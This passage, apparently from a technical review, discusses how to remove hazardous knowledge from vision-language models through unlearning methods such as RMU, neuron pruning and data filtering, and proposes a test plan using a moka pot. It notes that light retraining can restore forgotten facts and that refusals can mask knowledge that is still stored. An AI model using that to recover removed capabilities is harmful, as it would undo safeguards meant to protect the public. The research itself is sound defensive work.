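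The scoring method is less likely to explain why text unlearning scores better than image unlearning. Llama Guard's errors affect the scores for both, and text unlearning also scores better in LLaVA when refusal phrases are counted. Unlike a fact test, neither measure shows whether the model still has the knowledge.

Yao and colleagues' results are the hardest to attribute to differences in testing, because they used the same examples and test pictures throughout. Unlearning with text still worked better than unlearning with the original pictures, whereas in UNLINK-VL, image-and-text unlearning had much more effect on picture questions than text unlearning did. The most likely reason is again what the model was made to unlearn. A caption of a dangerous scene can contain most of what makes the request harmful, but the name "Taylor Swift" doesn't describe what she looks like. Yao and colleagues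 expect text to work less well for identities, kinds of object and fine visual details. If they are right, it may be easy to use text to stop a model from explaining a procedure that can be described in words, but much harder to use it to stop the model from recognising a particular piece of equipment in a photograph.

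## How to remove a capability under each answer

To remove a dangerous capability, a developer has to decide which weights to change, which examples to train on, and how to check that the capability is gone. The right choices depend on how the model stores the capability.

| If the model has | Change | Forget set | What else may suffer | Test most likely to reveal failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared store | Language-model layers that both modalities use | Text may be enough | Harmless subjects close to the target | New photographs of the subject |
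| Separate stores | Both stores | The same facts as text and as pictures | Related subjects in either modality | Every question in both forms |
| A shared store with separate routes | The store, as well as the routes into it | Text and pictures | Recognition, if the changes stay in the image route | An unfamiliar route to the same fact, such as a description without the name |

### Changing a shared store

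If text and images share one store, a developer can try to damage it using text alone. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) suits this purpose because it changes a model's internal states directly, instead of training the model to give different answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge.

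WMDP consists of four-option questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so specialists wrote about subjects that lead up to it, resemble it or form part of it, and removed any questions that seemed too sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't prove that it could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working procedure. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry).

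Li, Pan and colleagues tested an early version of RMU under the name CUT. They gave the original model sentences such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", and subtracted the internal state for the expert from the one for the novice. The result, d, is a direction that leads from expert to novice. They then trained the model to minimise

‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·d)‖² + α‖new(y) − old(y)‖²

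Here x is text about the dangerous subject and y is harmless text. "Old" and "new" are the internal states, at one chosen layer, of the original model and the model in training. The constant c sets how far to push the state, and α sets how strongly to protect harmless text. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Later versions push towards a random direction instead of d.

The researchers used biology papers and passages from GitHub as the forget set, not the test questions. In Zephyr-7B, a text-only model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Probes trained to read the correct answers from the model's internal states did only slightly better than chance, so the model was probably not just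 withholding answers. Accuracy on 122 biology questions that the researchers had kept private as too sensitive was similar to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

#### Damage to harmless neighbours

The general score doesn't reflect a large loss in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and security staff need. The researchers had collected harmless texts to protect these subjects, but they found that the method worked better when they used unrelated Wikipedia text instead, because texts on similar subjects could reteach what the model was meant to forget. They didn't try to remove chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*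 (2025) attributes this kind of damage to RMU changing every part of the model's internal state regardless of what it represents.

None of these tests involved images. Even if the model stores each concept once, RMU on text would protect against a photograph only if the photograph produced activations similar to those from text in the layers that RMU changed. In LLaVA, the identity of a pictured subject seems to appear late in the network, so changes to early layers might leave it intact.

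Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, used the unlearning method RMU to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities and keep seven others. The model then failed to name the three celebrities in 54% of pictures, up from 23%, but its accuracy on the other seven fell from 81% to 41%. When the question included a vague hint, such as the person's profession, the model named the three celebrities 79% of the time, compared with 90% before unlearning. So RMU hid some of the names without removing them. The test covered recognition in one small model, and RMU may do better on a broad subject such as virology than on three particular faces.

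### Covering both stores

If words and pictures have separate stores, the forget set has to present the same facts in both forms. Mixing text and picture examples also seems to help when the target is harmful answers. ModRoute, a method from Yao and colleagues, estimates how strongly each example would change the visual parts of the model and converts to text the examples that would change them most. In LLaVA, it reached 0.847 on a score that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones, compared with 0.575 for text alone and 0.524 for the original pictures and questions. Converting examples at random reached 0.826, so choosing which examples to convert added little to the gain from mixing.

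Another approach is to find the neurons that each modality uses. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, suspected that text and pictures of the same person activate different neurons, which would explain why unlearning with pictures often leaves typed answers intact. Their method, MANU, records each neuron's activity on the forget set and on a retain set, both with text alone and with pictures. It scores how much the neuron's average activity, how often it is active and its overall strength differ between the two kinds of input, and how much its activity varies. MANU adds the four scores, divides the forget-set total by the retain-set total, and sets the neurons with the highest ratios to zero.

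MANU is a poor choice if the model has a shared store, because a neuron that responds equally to text and pictures scores zero on three of its four measures. The method may therefore miss the neurons that hold a shared concept.

Its results also depend heavily on how many neurons it removes. The researchers used LLaVA-1.5-7B and fictional people, and averaged accuracy over typed and picture questions. Removing 2% of neurons lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten from 49.2% to 38.4% and on the others from 46.7% to 44.9%. Removing 10% lowered the scores to 34.8% and 34.2%, so the additional loss was mainly in accuracy on people the model was supposed to remember. Liu, Dou and colleagues call their study preliminary and leave WMDP to future work.

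### Editing the routes and the store

MANU scores neurons one at a time, but a fact may depend on a chain of them. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such chains. The method goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that most increases the chain's estimated influence on the answer. It builds one chain for text and another through the vision encoder for pictures. It then sets the chosen neurons to zero and retrains only those, using a version of RMU on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Balancing the two is meant to restore harmless knowledge that the same neurons supported.

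The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about invented people, including a comparison in which the researchers applied RMU to the whole model.

| What the method changed | Forgotten people, pictures | Forgotten people, typed | Other people, pictures | Other people, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.2% | 49.6% | 37.7% | 47.2% |
| Text path | 36.0% | 41.6% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
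| Image path | 32.0% | 49.6% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| Both paths | 4.8% | 9.3% | 58.2% | 36.3% |
| Whole model, with RMU | 8.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 11.0% |

Editing only one path had little effect, while editing both had a large effect on both kinds of question. But the 4.8% score is well below what guessing should give on multiple-choice questions, so, as with the hateful memes, missing knowledge alone probably doesn't explain it. The rise from 37.7% to 58.2% on pictures of other people probably comes from the extra training on the retain set, which improves those answers whether or not the edit was precise.

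The score on typed questions is also hard to explain. Editing only the image path left it at exactly 49.6%, as expected. Editing only the text path lowered it to 41.6%, but editing both lowered it to 9.3%, probably because the combined version also trained the text path on pictures. If so, the data mattered more than the choice of neurons, and the language side contains something that both kinds of question use.

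The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are smaller and more believable. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell from 56.8% to 38.4% with pictures and from 50.4% to 36.8% with text, while accuracy on other people fell by about five points or less. Li, Li and colleagues also tested MANU on this model, and it lowered the scores for forgotten people by less than two points. Balaji and colleagues tested CrossInf only on harmful answers, so its effect on facts is unknown.

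#### Broken links that look like forgetting

If images and text reach one store by separate routes, unlearning can break the image route and leave the store intact. *VL-Eraser* (2026) describes two ways to check for this after unlearning with pictures of people. One is to ask typed questions about the same people. The other is to restore the original connector, which translates pictures for the language model and may have changed during unlearning. If the model can then answer questions about the pictures again, the facts were still stored.

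From these checks on gradient ascent, the paper concludes that older methods tend to disrupt the link between modalities instead of fully erasing knowledge. Its own method first trains a small set of added weights to take over the unwanted knowledge from the rest of the model, then deletes those weights from the original model. This should work on a shared store if the first step gathers all of the model's knowledge of the subject. If that step only copies the knowledge, or gathers what pictures retrieve but misses what a typed name retrieves, some of the capability will remain. Typed questions are therefore a good test of this method too.

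Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, that changing only the language side leaves the visual representations in place. Their method, HFRU, changes the vision encoder. Lin and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, tested HFRU on pictures of celebrities. The model failed to name the forgotten celebrities in 99.7% of pictures and still named the others in 99.1%, which is far more precise than RMU was. But HFRU would block access to a dangerous procedure only through images.

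### Removing what pictures retrieve and keeping what names retrieve

*Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether a model should forget a subject in both modalities or lose only the visual knowledge. *MMUnlearner* aims to remove only the visual knowledge.

The method uses squared gradients to estimate how much each weight matters for pictures of the target and for everything that should be preserved, including typed questions about the target. Unlearning can then change only the weights that matter at least as much for the pictures as for what should be preserved. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning, again on multiple-choice questions about invented people.

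| Model | Forgotten people, pictures | Forgotten people, typed | Other people, pictures | Other people, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.8% → 31.2% | 38.4% → 34.2% | 45.2% → 44.2% | 37.5% → 35.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2% → 44.0% | 55.0% → 54.4% | 56.0% → 56.0% | 58.6% → 55.7% |

The separation was clearest in Qwen2-VL, which lost 11.2 points of accuracy on pictures of the people it was meant to forget and only 0.6 on typed questions about them. But the forgetting was far from complete. Assuming four options per question, Qwen2-VL lost about 37% of its above-chance accuracy on pictures, and LLaVA lost about 70%.

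LLaVA's scores on typed questions are less reliable than they look. Changing only its vision encoder lowered accuracy on typed questions about the forgotten people from 38.4% to 33.0%, which shouldn't happen if those questions bypass the encoder. Either the test included some image input or its results vary by several points between runs, so the 4.2-point drop in the table may mean little.

The results show that some weights matter much more for picture questions than for typed ones, at least in Qwen2-VL, but not that the model stores the facts twice. After unlearning, LLaVA misidentified a pictured architect as a marine biologist, but still gave the right birth year when asked about the same person by name. Unlearning could have removed a separate visual store, or the model could have failed to recognise the face and guessed.

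Removing a dangerous procedure fails if the model still answers typed questions about it. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting* suggests separating visual knowledge from textual knowledge, then removing one after the other. It warns against using pruning for this because it finds that visual knowledge is spread over many layers, where removing neurons can destabilise the whole model.

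### Leaving the material out of training

A developer who keeps hazardous material out of the training data doesn't need to know where the model would have stored it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that filtering pretraining text gives open-weight language models safeguards that resist tampering. This is an important advantage over unlearning, which retraining can often undo. However, developers have to filter the data before an expensive training run, and Li, Pan and colleagues note that users may add the knowledge by training the model further.

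Filtering text is probably not enough for a VLM, because it also learns from images. A text filter would catch a dangerous caption, or a scanned page if the training data included a transcription, but it would miss a dangerous diagram captioned only "Figure 3". What a model learns from such images may also affect its typed answers, as happened when Wen and colleagues taught models names from photographs.

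No published experiment appears to have filtered only the text in a VLM's training data and then tested for the same knowledge with images. The evidence on filtering images is indirect:

- *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) judges it computationally infeasible to filter unsafe images from a dataset the size of LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned images.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that remove sexual content and personal information, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.
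- *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image generator on 1.49 million real images that a safety classifier had rated safe, and it still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Further training on safe images alone raised the rate in every model tested.

The last result is a reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it may not apply to models that explain long technical procedures. An image generator could produce an unsafe picture by combining harmless elements, whereas explaining such a procedure requires many specific facts. Filtering also can't stop a user from uploading a scanned manual and asking the model to explain it. To prevent that, the developer needs refusals or some other control on use.

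### The missing benchmark

No benchmark yet seems to test whether unlearning removes hazardous technical knowledge in both text and images. WMDP uses only text. The Virology Capabilities Test includes images, but it measures what models can do, not whether a developer has removed an ability. Chunlin Liu and colleagues, who created UNLINK-VL, reviewed unlearning benchmarks and listed hazardous knowledge only among the text-only ones. The multimodal benchmarks they listed cover faces, visual concepts, misinformation and sensitive associations.

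A new benchmark could ask about knowledge close to the dangerous material, as WMDP does, which would limit the danger of publishing the benchmark. It could also use paired questions, like UNLINK-VL's, to compare modalities directly. The picture questions would be difficult to write, because a photograph of ordinary laboratory equipment may not identify any particular procedure, and a diagram that does could be too dangerous to release. Until such a benchmark exists, developers can test their methods on harmless concepts.

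### A test plan for a harmless procedure

A moka pot, a stovetop coffee maker, is a useful stand-in for a dangerous concept. It has a distinctive shape, and using it takes several steps in the right order, so it is closer to a dangerous procedure than a celebrity's birthplace is.

The developer writes 80 questions, such as how high to fill the water chamber and what to do when the pot gurgles. Each comes in three forms. One names the moka pot, one shows a photograph and refers to "this device", and one describes a metal pot in which steam pressure pushes hot water up through ground coffee. The description is included because a model may lose the link between the name and what it knows about the pot but keep other links. Sun and colleagues found that a model could often still identify a forgotten person from a combination of clues. The developer chooses the questions so that the model answers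 60 correctly in all three forms and gets 20 wrong in all three.

The developer makes three copies of the model and unlearns the 60 facts in each, using text for the first, pictures for the second and both for the third. All three get the same method and number of training steps, so any difference comes from the form of the data. Balaji and colleagues ran the same experiment twice and got quite different results for one model, so the developer should repeat each version several times.

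To test the removal, the developer asks every copy of the model all the questions in all three forms, using photographs that didn't appear in training. Some tests should use a diagram or a scanned instruction leaflet. The developer also asks what the pictured device is, to distinguish a loss of recognition from a loss of knowledge. Multiple-choice versions help detect facts that the model still stores but doesn't output. To measure side damage, the developer asks about a French press, which has a similar purpose to the device, and a small metal jug, which has a similar shape. Finally, the developer puts the original connector back to check whether the removal only broke the link between the pictures and the facts.

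The developer takes the copy of the model that went through unlearning with both modalities, briefly retrains it on typed versions of 20 of the 60 facts, and tests it on the other 40.

| What returns among the other 40 facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers to names and photographs | The facts survived, and something that both modalities use, such as a refusal, was blocking them |
| Answers to names only | The facts survived for text, but pictures still can't reach them or had a store of their own |
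| Neither | The model lost the facts, or the retraining was too brief |

If only the typed answers return, the developer should ask the model to name the pictured device before answering. If it then gets the facts right, people can get them from a photograph however the model stores them. The developer then does the reverse, retraining with photographs and testing with names. Lin and colleagues used only pictures for both retraining and testing, so they couldn't show whether retraining in one modality restores answers in the other. They did find large differences between methods. Retraining on a very small share of the forgotten pictures undid most of one method's forgetting, but MMUnlearner's forgetting lasted until they used about half.

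The 20 questions the model got wrong at the start are a control. If those answers improve too, the retraining is teaching the model new facts or making it better at guessing. Another copy retrained on an unrelated subject should recover nothing, as Lin and colleagues found when they retrained models on unrelated pictures. With 40 facts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test can detect a large recovery but not a small one. To compare two similar methods, the developer would need to repeat the test with several other devices.
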